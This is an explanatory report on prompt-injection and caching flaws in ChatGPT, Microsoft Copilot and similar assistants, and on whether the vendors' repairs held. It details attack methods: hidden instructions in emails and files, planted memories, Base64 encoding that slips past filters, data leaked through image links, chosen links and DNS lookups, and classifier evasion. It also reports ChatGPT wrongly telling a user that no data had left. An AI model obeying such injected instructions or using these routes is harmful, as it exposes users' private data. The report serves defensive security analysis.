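The check works only if the server reliably knows who is asking. If the server also looked up Bob's identity in the faulty cache, it could mistake him for Alice and send him her data, and the check would still pass. The user's identity should therefore come from somewhere else, such as a signed login token.

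The check also doesn't stop an attacker who has stolen a user's login token. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Reveals Redis Bug Behind ChatGPT User Data Exposure Incident* (2023) describes a second caching flaw, found by the researcher Gal Nagli. An attacker could send a ChatGPT user a doctored link that made a private login response look like a stylesheet, a harmless file that controls a page's appearance. Cloudflare, the company that delivered ChatGPT's pages, would then store a copy of the response where the attacker could collect it. The attacker could use the login token in that copy to take over the account, and every later request would look to OpenAI's servers like the victim's own. OpenAI repaired this flaw within two hours of Nagli's report. The Hacker News took that speed as a sign of how serious the flaw was, but it reported no retest.

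### The flaw in shared chats

In October 2026 the security company Parameter Labs reported a flaw through which ChatGPT users could expose their private chats just by opening a link to someone else's conversation. The fault was in how the web page displayed the shared chat, so the attacker did not need to trick the model.

ChatGPT can preview web code that appears in a conversation. Because that code could be malicious, ChatGPT runs it in a frame (a page within the page) at a separate web address, where it can't touch the user's account. Punto Informatico's *ChatGPT* explains how the attack escaped from this frame. The shared chat also contained an interactive graph, and to draw it ChatGPT loaded a library called MathLive into the main page. MathLive includes an on-screen keyboard for typing formulas, which accepted messages from other windows without checking who had sent them. The preview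 could therefore send web code to the keyboard, which inserted it into the main page.

From there the attacker's code ran as if it belonged to ChatGPT. According to Infobae's *Un fallo de ChatGPT permitía acceder a conversaciones privadas* (2026), the code could list the victim's conversations, open chats the victim had never shared, send parts of them to another server, and take actions from the account. In Parameter's first version of the attack, the victim had to press the preview button. The researchers then built a version that opened the preview automatically.

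Parameter reported the flaw on 18 October. OpenAI reproduced it, raised its priority from P2 to P1 on 21 October, and blocked the attack on 26 October. The fix was server-side, according to RBC-Ukraine. Parameter published its findings on 28 October. OpenAI paid the researchers $5,000, which Willison thought might be low for a flaw with such a wide reach.

MathLive's maintainers separately changed the default that had made the attack possible. From version 0.111.2, released on 31 October, the keyboard accepts messages only from its own site unless a developer explicitly allows others. Any site that installs the update benefits. But Parameter had published the attack method three days before the release, so other sites that used the keyboard in a similar way may have been exposed during that time.

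Parameter tested only its own accounts and said it had found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against real users. This is only mildly reassuring, because an outside researcher can't search OpenAI's server logs and would have been unlikely to find such evidence even if it existed. Menow's *ChatGPT : un lien piégé pouvait exposer des conversations privées* says that the report does not establish a campaign of theft.

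Shared chats had earlier flaws too. Imperva's *XSS Marks the Spot* describes a way to run an attacker's code through a shared conversation by making it load a file from a public custom chatbot. BeyondMachines' *Vulnerability in ChatGPT allowed for malicious SVG injection* describes another flaw, which let shared chats display misleading or harmful images written as code. OpenAI reportedly turned off link sharing while a full fix for that flaw was pending. The flaws involved different parts of the page, so repairing one would not necessarily have prevented the next. In each case, ChatGPT displayed a stranger's content on a site the visitor trusted and was often logged in to.

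OpenAI could address that condition more directly by showing shared chats at a separate web address with no access to the visitor's account, so that any code that escaped from a preview would have no private chats to read. Users can get much the same protection by following advice passed on by RBC-Ukraine to open links from unknown sources in a private browser tab without logging in. Without account access, it is harder to continue a shared conversation, which is one reason a vendor might keep the more convenient design.

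### The cross-account flaw of September 2026

A month earlier, Check Point Research, part of an Israeli security company, had disclosed a flaw that combined a software fault with prompt injection. ChatGPT runs code for each user in a container, a closed-off environment that should have no contact with other users' containers. Containers sometimes need to install software, but direct internet access would be risky, so OpenAI let them fetch packages from an internal service running JFrog Artifactory.

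All the containers could reach this service, and they could write to it as well as download from it. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* explains that a container could attach text to an item in the store, and a container belonging to a different account could read it moments later, even though OpenAI had meant to keep the accounts apart. If the data was too long for one note, the researchers split it up and reassembled it at the other end.

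The attacker still had to get the victim's ChatGPT to look there, which could happen through a malicious prompt, a shared conversation or a custom chatbot, according to ETN's *ChatGPT:stä löytyi vakava tietoturva-aukko*. When the victim next asked an ordinary question, ChatGPT answered it but also carried out the attacker's hidden instructions. In the demonstration, it took information from the victim's connected Gmail account and left it in the store for the attacker. The victim saw a normal answer, with only a small note that ChatGPT had used Gmail.

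OpenAI confirmed to Check Point that it had taken the internal service out of use. This closed the route the researchers had found, but it did not make the model any less likely to follow the hidden instructions. Those instructions might still work if an attacker found another way to move data between accounts or out of ChatGPT. *ChatGPT data leakage via a hidden outbound channel*, an earlier report from Check Point Research, described a different route out of the same kind of environment.

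OpenAI's confirmation, as TechRadar reports it, also covers only the service that Check Point identified. ChatGPT's containers presumably still need software packages, so OpenAI must have replaced the service or found another way to supply them. To prevent the same flaw, any replacement has to stop containers from writing anything that another account can read. An outside tester could check that by writing a note from one account and trying to read it from another, as Check Point did.

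### Data that stays out after the repair

In January 2025 the cloud-security company Wiz found that anyone could open a database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek over the internet without a password. It contained users' chat histories and secret keys for the company's systems. DeepSeek closed off access after Wiz contacted it. The repair was simple, and anyone could confirm it by trying to open the database again.

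But closing the database could not undo any copying that had already happened. DeepSeek could make stolen secret keys useless by replacing them, but a stranger who had copied a conversation about someone's illness could still read it after the repair. Similarly, password resets and new login tokens can stop an attacker from getting back into an account, but they can't undo the exposure of anything the attacker has already read.

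The March 2023 leak also left copies behind, because some subscription emails went to the wrong people and repairing redis-py did not remove them from those inboxes. OpenAI searched its logs and compared several sources of data to identify people whose details might have leaked, so it could contact them. Telling people may be the most useful thing a company can do once their data has leaked, since they can then watch for fraud or warn others named in a chat.

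In mid-2025, shared ChatGPT conversations turned up in search engines because users had created public links to them and an option in the sharing window allowed search engines to list them. The feature worked as OpenAI had designed it, with no caching error or account break-in, but some users evidently did not expect strangers to find their conversations through a search.

OpenAI removed the option and asked search engines to take the pages out of their results. Removing a page from search results makes it much harder to find, but does not delete the page or any copies others have made. By the time OpenAI acted, archives and individuals had saved some of the conversations. Deleting a shared link does not remove such copies either. Infobae notes OpenAI's warning that anyone with a link can read the conversation and share it.

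Users therefore needed different advice in 2025 and in 2026. Deleting old shared links could reduce the exposure of chats that search engines had listed, but it would have done nothing against Parameter's attack, which, as Menow points out, reached chats the victim had never shared. Opening the stranger's link while logged out would have helped against that attack.

### Whether code repairs lasted longer

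The redis-py case gives the best reason to expect code repairs to last. Version 4.5.5 closes interrupted connections by default and will keep doing so until somebody edits the code. A test can show whether the library still follows that rule. Tests of a model give weaker evidence, because differently worded input can change what the model does even if the vendor has changed nothing. Rehberger, for example, reported a successful attack on Claude within weeks of a test that Anthropic's strengthened classifier had passed.

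But somebody often does edit it, which is how the same fault came back in 3.0 and 4.2. In version 4.5.3, engineers fixed one case and missed a closely related one, as can also happen with a jailbreak. The difference was that drago-balto could demonstrate the gap with a script, which the maintainers could then use to check their next attempt. Without a test that ran on every later version, the next well-meant change might have undone even a correct repair.

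Nobody can show that a repair has worked unless they can reproduce the fault. *URGENT* describes a case in which an independent researcher, Adam Uzonyi, was using ChatGPT normally and received detailed information that had not come from his account or files. The vendor's bounty programme classified the report as critical and paid him $2,000. The write-up suggests that shared servers or a retrieval system could have mixed up two customers' data, but does not establish this. The model might also have repeated training data or made the details up. Each explanation calls for a different repair.

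The comparison is also weak because most of these cases come from a single company. Anyone can read redis-py's code and run its tests, but OpenAI's ownership check and its repairs to shared chats are on its own servers, where outsiders can test them only by attacking the live product. The Parameter repair was also only a week old when Infobae reported it on 2 November, so "held so far" means very little there. The cases do support the narrower conclusion that code faults with a known cause were easier to repair in a way that someone could check. Outsiders could check redis-py, and within days they found that its first repair was incomplete.

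## Closing the routes by which ChatGPT could send data out

No test can confirm that a model will ignore the next hidden instructions it reads. So OpenAI has relied heavily on closing ChatGPT's outbound channels to stop attackers from stealing data through prompt injection. From 2023 to 2026, researchers repeatedly found channels that OpenAI had missed, or ways past its checks on channels it knew about.

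| Channel | Reported | Fixed | What OpenAI changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Images in the web app | 9 April 2023 | December 2023, partly | The app checks an image's address before loading it |
| Images in the macOS app | June 2024 | September 2024 | The app no longer loads images that carry data to outside servers |
| Links opened by Deep Research (ShadowLeak) | 18 June 2025 | Early August 2025 | ChatGPT may not alter the links it opens |
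| A choice among ready-made links (ZombieAgent) | 26 September 2025 | 16 December 2025 | Limits on opening links found in emails |
| Domain lookups by ChatGPT's code container | Not stated | 20 February 2026 | Not stated |
| Pop-up windows in Lockdown Mode | Not stated | By 6 November 2026 | Extra safeguards, not described |

### Image links and the first URL check

An image in one of ChatGPT's answers can carry data out, because the app on the user's device has to request the image from an outside server. An attacker can use hidden instructions to tell the model to add private text to the end of the image's web address, and the attacker's server then logs that text when the app requests the image. The image can be invisible, and the user doesn't have to click anything.

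Johann Rehberger disclosed this flaw to OpenAI on 9 April 2023, as he recounts in *ChatGPT Plugins*. He had reported the same flaw in Microsoft's Bing Chat a day earlier, and Microsoft fixed it by 15 June, according to *Bing Chat*, a post on his blog, Embrace The Red. Anthropic took two weeks that July to fix it in Claude. It made users click before an image loads, as Rehberger describes in *Anthropic Claude Data Exfiltration Vulnerability Fixed*, on the same blog.

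On 12 December, Rehberger published a demonstration in which a custom version of ChatGPT, named "The Thief", asked users for their email address and password and sent the answers to an outside server, as SecurityWeek reported. OpenAI released its first fix within about ten days, perhaps because of the publicity, after taking eight months in all. The web app now sent each image's address to an OpenAI service called url_safe and loaded the image only if the service approved. Willison (2023) found this design "a bit weird". OpenAI could have blocked all images from outside servers instead.

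Microsoft had used a content security policy, a list of permitted servers that a website sends to the browser, where anyone can read it. OpenAI kept its rule on its own servers, so researchers had to infer it from the service's responses. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, Rehberger describes trying 36 addresses on his own site, one for each letter and digit. The service approved nine. It accepted the picture for "a" and refused the one for "d", for no reason he could see. The approved addresses still let him spell out "hi" in two requests. This was much slower than before, when a single image could carry details of a conversation. He called the repair a step in the right direction and suggested that OpenAI also limit the number of images in each answer.

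*A New Era in LLM Security* (2024) worked out that the service also approved any link that had already appeared in the conversation, whether the user had typed it or a plugin had returned it. Attackers write some of the material that plugins return, so the researchers could get the address they wanted into the conversation first and then have ChatGPT load it as an image. OpenAI may have assumed that ChatGPT could not have invented a link that was already in the conversation to carry a secret.

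A list of trusted sites can also fail because many legitimate websites offer redirects, links that begin on their own domain and forward the visitor elsewhere. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that if a check covers only the first domain, an attacker can sometimes send a request through a trusted site to a hostile one. Rehberger presented further bypasses of url_safe at Black Hat Europe in 2024. He writes in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* that OpenAI stopped them with changes around August 2025.

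### The apps without the check, and a planted memory

The repair protected only apps that called the url_safe check from the user's device. In December 2023, ChatGPT's iOS app did not call it. Rehberger warned that OpenAI would have to add the check to each app separately, and suggested running it on the server to protect every app. In 2024, OpenAI released macOS and Android apps without the check.

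The omission became more serious when OpenAI gave ChatGPT a memory, which stores notes for use in later conversations. In May 2024 Rehberger reported that a web page could plant false memories through prompt injection. OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue rather than a security concern. A month later he sent a demonstration that combined a planted memory with the unprotected images. Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* describes how the victim had ChatGPT read a malicious page once, which planted a memory telling it to add every later message and reply to the address of an invisible image. The macOS app then sent the attacker the rest of that conversation and the ones the victim started afterwards.

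OpenAI fixed the macOS app in September 2024 with version 1.2024.247, which stopped the app from sending conversations out through images. Websites and documents could still plant memories. Rehberger advised users to review their stored memories regularly and delete any they did not recognise.

On its own, the flaw in the May report was a way to make ChatGPT give wrong or misleading answers. Combined with the missing image check, which OpenAI already knew about, it allowed continuous surveillance. Blocking the image route removed that danger for the time being, but a planted memory would become just as serious again if someone found another way to send data out. Tenable's *HackedGPT* later listed seven flaws and attack techniques in ChatGPT, including persistent attacks and theft of private information from users' saved memories.

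### ShadowLeak and requests from OpenAI's servers

In February 2025 OpenAI launched Deep Research, a mode in which ChatGPT reads sources and writes a report. Users can connect it to their Gmail. On 18 June the cybersecurity company Radware told OpenAI that a single email could make Deep Research leak the contents of an inbox. The email contained hidden instructions to find an employee's name and address and open a web link with those details attached. The victim only had to ask Deep Research for a report on the day's emails.

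With images, the request had come from the user's own device, but Deep Research opened the link from OpenAI's servers, so the victim saw nothing and an employer's network monitoring could not detect the request. Radware's *ShadowLeak* reports that the researchers found no restriction comparable to url_safe on the addresses the agent could open. OpenAI's check ran when the app displayed an answer, and this attack sent the data out before then.

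Deep Research had other defences, and Radware needed several attempts to get past them. The model refused a plain request to send personal details to an outside address. Later versions of the email got it to try, but it sometimes left the details out, and some requests failed. Finally, the researchers had it convert the details into Base64, which turns text into an apparently random string, and presented this as a security measure. Any filter that examined the request afterwards would have received only the string. Radware says this version worked every time in repeated tests. OpenAI gives a success rate of 50% for an email with the same wording, but Radware had sent OpenAI several variants, including a more reliable one on 19 June, so the two figures may describe different versions.

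Sources give two dates for the repair because OpenAI did not tell Radware when it made the change. Radware says the attack had stopped working by early August, and OpenAI marked the report as resolved on 3 September. The earlier date matches Rehberger's account of stronger URL checks around August. A Radware spokesperson told The Record that the company had seen no real-world use of the attack (*OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent*). This offers little reassurance, since Radware also says a business customer would find the attack nearly impossible to detect.

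### ZombieAgent and the choice of a link

After ShadowLeak, OpenAI prohibited ChatGPT from changing web addresses. It could open a link exactly as received but could not add anything to it, even if told to, so an attacker could no longer have ChatGPT write a victim's name into an address.

But ChatGPT can also reveal something by choosing which address to open. Suppose an email contains one link for each letter and each digit. ChatGPT opens the link for "a", then the one for "n", then "n" again, and the attacker reads "ann" in the server's log. ChatGPT has not changed a single character of any link. If the attacker supplies *n* links and ChatGPT opens *k* of them in order, the most information the attacker can receive is

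information = k × log₂(n) bits

With 36 links, each request carries about 5.2 bits. A four-digit PIN takes four requests, and a forty-character postal address takes forty, which is slow but still practical for a program.

Schwartzman had published this idea in June 2024, in *Exfiltration of personal information from ChatGPT via prompt injection*, more than a year before OpenAI fixed ShadowLeak. He found that ChatGPT already refused to open an address unless it appeared in the prompt. He hid instructions and a link for each of several age ranges in a long piece of code that a victim might paste into ChatGPT, and ChatGPT opened the link that matched the user's age. ChatGPT could also guess the age from a remark such as "I graduated high-school today", and a filter that searched for the user's stored details could miss a guess like that.

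He also found that ChatGPT would open a shortened form of any link in the prompt. By cutting each link to a different length, he could send one digit per link, so seven links were enough for a seven-digit postal code. He thought a stricter check could stop this second method, but it would not have stopped the first, which used only complete links. His report to OpenAI through the bounty platform Bugcrowd was marked not applicable.

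Radware reported the attack it named ZombieAgent on 26 September 2025. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes 37 links, one for each letter and digit plus one for a space. The researchers could keep the characters in order by supplying a separate set of links for each position in the message. A message of up to *b* letters and digits would need 36*b* links, or 360 for ten characters. ChatGPT would then never have to open the same link twice, which would avoid problems if the system stored a page after the first visit and didn't request it again.

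OpenAI had also tried to stop attackers from combining emails with planted memories. Once ChatGPT had used a connected service such as Gmail, it could not use its memory in the same chat, and it could not open an attacker's links from memory. Radware got around both restrictions by having ChatGPT use its memory first and Gmail second. A malicious file planted a memory telling ChatGPT to read a certain email before answering each message, and that email contained the links. The researchers also changed a stored medical history so that ChatGPT gave harmful advice, which no restriction on links could prevent because the attack doesn't need to send data out.

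Bugcrowd reproduced the attack on 30 September, and OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December, 81 days after the first report. According to *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, ChatGPT would no longer open a link from an email unless the link met certain conditions, such as appearing in a well-known public index.

### Opening only addresses that are already public

On 28 January 2026 OpenAI explained the principle behind its newer checks. It runs a crawler, a program that visits public web pages and records their addresses as a search engine does. The crawler has no access to anyone's conversations or accounts. Before ChatGPT opens a page or loads an image by itself, the software compares the full address with the crawler's records. If P is the set of recorded addresses, the rule is

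load address u automatically only if u ∈ P

An attacker can still have ChatGPT write Alice's diagnosis into an address, but the crawler is very unlikely to have recorded that address beforehand, so the request fails the check. ChatGPT must then look for another site or show the user a warning. The rule also blocks most of the earlier tricks. A shortened link is a different address, so it needs its own entry in the records, and a page no longer passes just because its domain is trusted. Radware's links would also fail unless the crawler had already found them.

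An attacker can get round that last condition by using pages the crawler has already found. Rehberger points out that anyone with a fairly large website probably already has 36 pages in OpenAI's index, and can assign a letter or digit to each. He adds that OpenAI acknowledges this in its technical paper on the rule. With 1,296 pages (36 × 36), each request could carry two characters, making the leak faster.

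Rehberger suggests preventing ChatGPT from visiting the same address twice in a session, though he had not checked whether OpenAI already did so. An attacker with only 36 pages could then not repeat a letter, but one with 360 could use a separate set for each position, as Radware did. Limiting how many pages ChatGPT may open per request would restrict both attackers. In 2024 Schwartzman found a limit of ten addresses per prompt, which would cap a 36-page attack at about 52 bits per prompt. But a limit that low would also hinder a research agent that has to read dozens of sources.

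The rule also has exceptions. As Rehberger understands it, ChatGPT treats any address in a user's own message as safe for that chat. If this includes addresses in pasted text, Schwartzman's first attack might still work, since his victims pasted the links themselves. Websites can also ask OpenAI not to catalogue them, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT generated links* says that ChatGPT then asks the user to confirm every link to those sites. OpenAI had rejected a strict list of approved sites partly because people who see frequent warnings learn to click through them. The same worry applies to these confirmations, since users of Anthropic's coding agent approve the great majority of permission prompts.

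A good rule also has to cover every feature that can open a link. *An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection* (2026) includes a test logged on 3 February 2026, six days after OpenAI's announcement. In that test, an invented victim's date of birth still reached an outside server as part of a web address. The researchers presented it as a proof of concept and did not measure how often it worked. They may have used a feature that OpenAI had not yet protected, or one of the rule's exceptions. According to the abstract of a talk at AppSec Day Israel (2026), ChatGPT's scheduled tasks could get malicious addresses past its web checks. Rehberger worried that some of OpenAI's developers might not know about the rule and would release features without it.

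### Domain lookups from the code container

OpenAI designed the containers in which ChatGPT runs code to have no direct internet access. In January 2026 Willison (2026) tested one and found that web requests from the code failed. Check Point Research found that the container could still look up domain names.

Before a computer can contact a website, it has to look up the numerical address for the site's name. If its lookup server doesn't have the address, the query passes from server to server until it reaches one controlled by the domain's owner. An attacker who owns a domain can therefore collect a victim's data by having the computer look up names that begin with pieces of it and recording the queries. These lookups don't open a web page, so the rule about public addresses doesn't apply.

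OpenAI had blocked ordinary connections from ChatGPT's container but left the DNS lookup service running as part of the container's normal operation. Check Point Research used the service to send summaries of a user's messages to an outside server. In one demonstration, a custom version of ChatGPT posed as a doctor and leaked a patient's name and medical assessment from an uploaded file of test results. The researchers also gained remote control of the container by encoding commands in the answers to the lookups.

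The model's training offered little protection, because the model assumed that the container could not send anything out and so did not treat the lookups as a data transfer that needed the user's consent. When the researchers asked whether the file had gone anywhere, ChatGPT said that it had not. This answer matched the container's intended design, but ChatGPT had no way to observe the leak.

OpenAI told Check Point that it had already found the underlying problem itself, and it finished deploying the fix on 20 February 2026. The Hacker News (2026) reported no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. Aizen (2025) may have noticed it much earlier. In *RCE & DNS Exfiltration in ChatGPT Canvas*, he claims to have demonstrated a leak through domain lookups between December 2024 and January 2025, and says OpenAI dismissed his report. No independent source has confirmed this, and his leak may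 have had a different cause.

Closing domain lookups did not affect the internal package service that Check Point later used for its cross-account attack.

### Lockdown Mode and its bypass

Lockdown Mode removes many of the routes by which data could leave, whereas the public-address rule checks each request. OpenAI introduced the mode for enterprise customers on 13 February 2026, a week before it finished the domain-lookup repair, and began extending it to personal accounts on 4 June. When a user turns it on, ChatGPT reads web pages only from copies stored inside OpenAI's network, so a hidden instruction to open an attacker's page sends nothing to the attacker. OpenAI disables some other features because it cannot give "strong deterministic guarantees" that they are safe. The code that enforces these restrictions gives the same result however persuasive the injected instructions are.

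OpenAI's help page, quoted by Willison (2026), says the mode is meant to prevent the last stage of a data theft, when the data is sent out. A malicious file can still make ChatGPT give a wrong answer. According to The Decoder, users can also turn the mode off for a single chat, which is convenient when they need live web access but removes the protection from that chat.

Willison liked the design, but reasoned that if ChatGPT needs a special setting to prevent data theft reliably, its default settings do not give robust protection against a determined attacker. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, replied in effect that most people do not need the setting. He said it is for people at higher risk because of who they are or what data they handle, and that for them the loss of features is worthwhile. OpenAI says in its FAQ that prompt injection "is not currently a major risk" but could become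 a larger one. Both statements may be fair estimates of the present danger, but they are harder to apply to someone who has connected a mailbox full of medical letters and doesn't think of herself as a high-risk user.

Check Point later bypassed Lockdown Mode through ChatGPT's preview of web code, which runs in a closed-off frame. If the code tried to contact an outside server, ChatGPT asked the user for approval. It also intercepted the function that opens new windows. But the frame's permissions still allowed pop-up windows that were free of the frame's restrictions. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* explains that the researchers created another frame inside the preview. The new frame had its own, unmodified copy of the function, so the researchers could open a window that ChatGPT did not intercept.

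Opening a window at an outside address sends that address to the outside server, so the attacker could use it to send data out, much like the image links of 2023. The window could also show a false login page or offer malware, and Check Point described a version that opened without a click. OpenAI added safeguards on its own servers. TechRadar reported the fix on 6 November 2026 but didn't say when it was made, or whether OpenAI had removed the permission for pop-ups or intercepted the function in more places. Removing the permission would be closer to a class-level fix, because it would apply to every frame a researcher might create.

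### Whether the repairs were too narrow

In *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), OpenAI aims to limit the damage when an injection succeeds, since it does not claim to recognise every malicious instruction. It compares ChatGPT to a customer-service worker whose company limits the refunds they can issue because some customers will lie successfully. OpenAI is sceptical of filters that sort incoming text into safe and malicious, because detecting a well-written injection is as difficult as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. It says the model's training defeats most of the attacks it knows about. For the rest, it relies on a system called Safe Url, which checks outgoing requests for information from the conversation. If Safe Url finds any, it blocks the request or asks the user. OpenAI uses it in ordinary chats, Deep Research and the Atlas browser.

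This is a reasonable approach, but OpenAI's earlier repairs often fell short of it. The clearest example is the ban on altering links, whose weakness was already public when OpenAI introduced it in 2025. Rehberger had spelled out a word one letter at a time in December 2023, and Schwartzman had shown in 2024 that a choice among unaltered links was enough to leak data. The phone and desktop apps lacked checks even though Rehberger had told OpenAI which app was exposed and why new ones would be too. Schwartzman predicted an endless game of cat and mouse as long as ChatGPT could open addresses supplied by users, and recommended removing that ability, at least temporarily.

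The repairs made theft through links much harder. In 2023 an attacker needed one image to collect details of a conversation. By 2026, against a feature that enforces the public-address rule, an attacker needs dozens of pages that OpenAI's crawler has already recorded, and has to get ChatGPT to open them in the right order. OpenAI can also notice a long series of requests more easily in its logs. Rehberger, who has criticised these repairs since the first one, called the rule "a significant improvement" but said that the problem was not solved. Slowing a leak protects a whole mailbox better than it protects a password or the answer to a yes-or-no question about someone's health, which takes a single bit.

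However, the new rule only makes it harder to send data out through links. Someone who discovered the domain-lookup channel in January 2026 could ignore the rule and send whole summaries. Finding such a channel takes skill, and the public cases came from researchers, so ordinary criminals may well have found ChatGPT a poor target. But nobody outside OpenAI can measure that, because the server-side attacks left victims so little to see.

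On this evidence, OpenAI greatly improved its checks on links, but its control over which parts of ChatGPT could reach the outside remained incomplete. In 2024, the macOS app did not use the URL check that OpenAI already had, so a better rule would not have helped. OpenAI could reduce the risk of a missed check by sending all of ChatGPT's outgoing traffic, including image requests and domain lookups, through one controlled exit that blocks anything it does not recognise. If a developer forgot about the rule, the new feature would be unable to connect, and the developer would probably notice the mistake before an attacker did.

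## Fixing leaks in Microsoft, Salesforce and Google workplace assistants

A workplace assistant usually has the same access as the employee who uses it. Microsoft 365 Copilot, for example, can search an employee's work email, files, internal websites and Teams chats. Microsoft and Salesforce, like OpenAI with its URL rules, tried to stop their assistants from sending data to unknown servers, but researchers got data out through domains the two companies trusted.

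Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Personal are separate products, so a flaw or repair in one may not exist in the other. Microsoft 365 Copilot is for organisations and reads their data. Copilot Personal is the consumer chatbot in Windows and the Edge browser, and users can connect their own mail and files to it.

### EchoLeak and the controls it got past

In January 2025 Aim Labs, Aim Security's research team, told Microsoft that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot send company data to an attacker without the victim clicking anything. The flaw, which the team named EchoLeak, is catalogued as CVE-2025-32711. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, Ravia (2025) explains how the attack got past four controls.

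Copilot retrieves only messages that seem relevant to the user's question. The researchers therefore wrote a long email with headings for many subjects, such as onboarding and leave of absence, and repeated their instructions under each heading. If an employee asked about any of these subjects, Copilot could retrieve the email and add it to the model's input.

Microsoft's injection classifier should have blocked the email before the model read it. The researchers avoided detection by wording the instructions as if they were meant for the human recipient, without mentioning Copilot or AI. Real managers also send emails asking for confidential figures, so a classifier that blocked every such request would produce many false positives.

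The instructions told Copilot to choose the most sensitive information it had and add it to a web address on the attacker's server. Copilot removed outside links from its answers if they were written in the usual form of Markdown, a simple formatting language. But Markdown also lets a writer put the address on a separate line, like a footnote, and Copilot didn't remove links and images written that way. The researchers used an image because a user would have had to click a link.

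The last control was a content security policy that allowed images only from a list of trusted domains. The researchers searched those domains for a service that would fetch another address on request and found one in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for internal websites, but the victim had to accept an invitation first. A preview service in Teams needed no invitation. The browser requested the image from Teams, which forwarded the request, including the stolen data, to the attacker's server. The email also told Copilot not to cite it, so the victim could not see from the answer that the email was a source.

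Microsoft had begun fixing the flaw by April 2025 and finished the fix on its own servers in May, according to a timeline that *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) compiled from public reports. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* also dates the finished patch to May. Microsoft reported no real attacks. It gave the flaw a CVSS severity score of 9.3, while the National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

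Public information about the repair covers only part of the chain.

| Control | How the attack got past it | Repair that Reddy and Gujral report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Injection classifier | Wording aimed at a human reader | None |
| Link filter | Links in the footnote style | Copilot strips such links from incoming outside content |
| Image filter | Images in the footnote style | Copilot strips embedded images from incoming outside content |
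| List of trusted domains | A Teams service forwarded the request | None |

Reddy and Gujral did not test Copilot, so even their account of the two reported repairs is second-hand. If Copilot removes the attacker's address before the model reads the email, the model has nowhere to send the data. But an attacker might spell out the address in words and have the model assemble it, so Copilot also needs a reliable filter on its answers. It is less clear whether Microsoft fixed that filter. Microsoft also reportedly added options to stop Copilot from using outside messages in some situations.

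The attack worked only if all four controls failed, so Microsoft could have stopped it by fixing any one of them. The other three may still be flawed, even though the original attack no longer works.

Microsoft had dealt with a flaw similar to EchoLeak a year earlier. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw that a researcher found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in February 2024. A phishing email made Copilot search the victim's inbox and hide the results, as invisible characters, in a link that the victim then had to click. Microsoft fixed it that July. EchoLeak needed no click, and Willison (2025) called it an extended variant of earlier attacks on other products. Amazon fixed a similar flaw in its business assistant, Amazon Q, by no longer displaying links. Attackers can't get around that rule by formatting a link differently, but a tool for searching company documents is less useful if it can't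 link to them.

### Microsoft's case for several layers

Two months after the EchoLeak repair, Microsoft (2025) described how it defends its products against prompt injection. It divides its defences into probabilistic ones, which make an attack less likely to work, and deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail whatever the model does.

Injection classifiers are probabilistic, and so is Spotlighting, Microsoft's method of marking outside text so that the model can tell it apart from the user's request. The software can put random markers around an email, insert a special character between its words, or encode the whole email in a format such as Base64. The system prompt tells the model not to obey the marked text.

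Because some injections will still succeed, Microsoft also tries to limit the damage. Customers can use sensitivity labels to control which files Copilot uses, software blocks known ways of sending data out, and users must approve some actions, such as sending an email that Copilot has drafted. In separate guidance, Microsoft advises developers to assume that some attacks will succeed and to combine both kinds of defence.

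Layered controls help most when they fail independently. If four independent controls each miss one attack in ten, only one attack in 10,000 gets through all four. But an attacker who has found a way past each control can use all four bypasses in every attempt. In EchoLeak, the footnote style alone defeated two of the controls. A deterministic rule guarantees only what it checks. The content security policy kept the browser from contacting domains outside Microsoft's list, but the data left through Teams, which was on the list.

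In their theoretical comparison of defences, Reddy and Gujral expect that marking outside text would not have prevented the leak. They expect that a strict list of allowed image sources would have worked better, as would an image server that fetches only addresses with a valid signature. The server would have refused the attacker's address, which would have had no signature.

Ravia identifies an earlier cause of EchoLeak, which he calls a "scope violation" because an email from outside the organisation got the model to use data from inside it. Reddy and Gujral suggest that Copilot should answer from internal sources by default and include outside messages only when the user asks. This would have stopped EchoLeak in many ordinary searches, but employees often need an answer that combines a customer's email with an internal file. Microsoft is researching a less drastic approach, a system called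 FIDES that uses information-flow control to track where data came from and restrict where it may go.

Microsoft also says that when someone reports a flaw, it looks for variants and protects against the general class of flaw. For example, it says that after Rehberger reported an image leak, it also blocked certain untrusted links.

### Reprompt in consumer Copilot

On 31 August 2025 the data-security company Varonis reported a flaw in Copilot Personal, and Microsoft released a fix on 13 January 2026, according to Red Hot Cyber. The attack required the victim to click one link to Microsoft's own Copilot site. Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) explains that the link contained a prompt in its q parameter, the part of the address that fills in Copilot's text box. Copilot then ran the prompt as if the logged-in user had typed it.

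Spotlighting marks documents and web pages as untrusted, so it would help little here, where the attacker's text arrived as the user's own request. Ordinary code can deal with this more reliably by having the page fill in the text box and wait for the user to press Enter.

Copilot had a check to remove private data from the web addresses it fetched. Varonis tested the check with an invented secret phrase. Copilot removed the phrase from its first request, but Varonis's researchers had told it to do everything twice, and the second request contained the phrase. The attacker's server could then reply with further instructions and collect the user's location, personal details and a summary of their last conversation, one step at a time. This continued even if the user closed the tab.

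Varonis thinks Microsoft probably limited the check to the first request for performance reasons. Dolev Taler, the Varonis researcher behind the finding, said Microsoft had "improperly designed" the safeguard without working out how someone might exploit the gap, according to aggregoctt's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot*. Both explanations come from outside Microsoft. Varonis recommends that vendors apply such checks to every repeated or follow-up request, but it does not say whether Microsoft did so.

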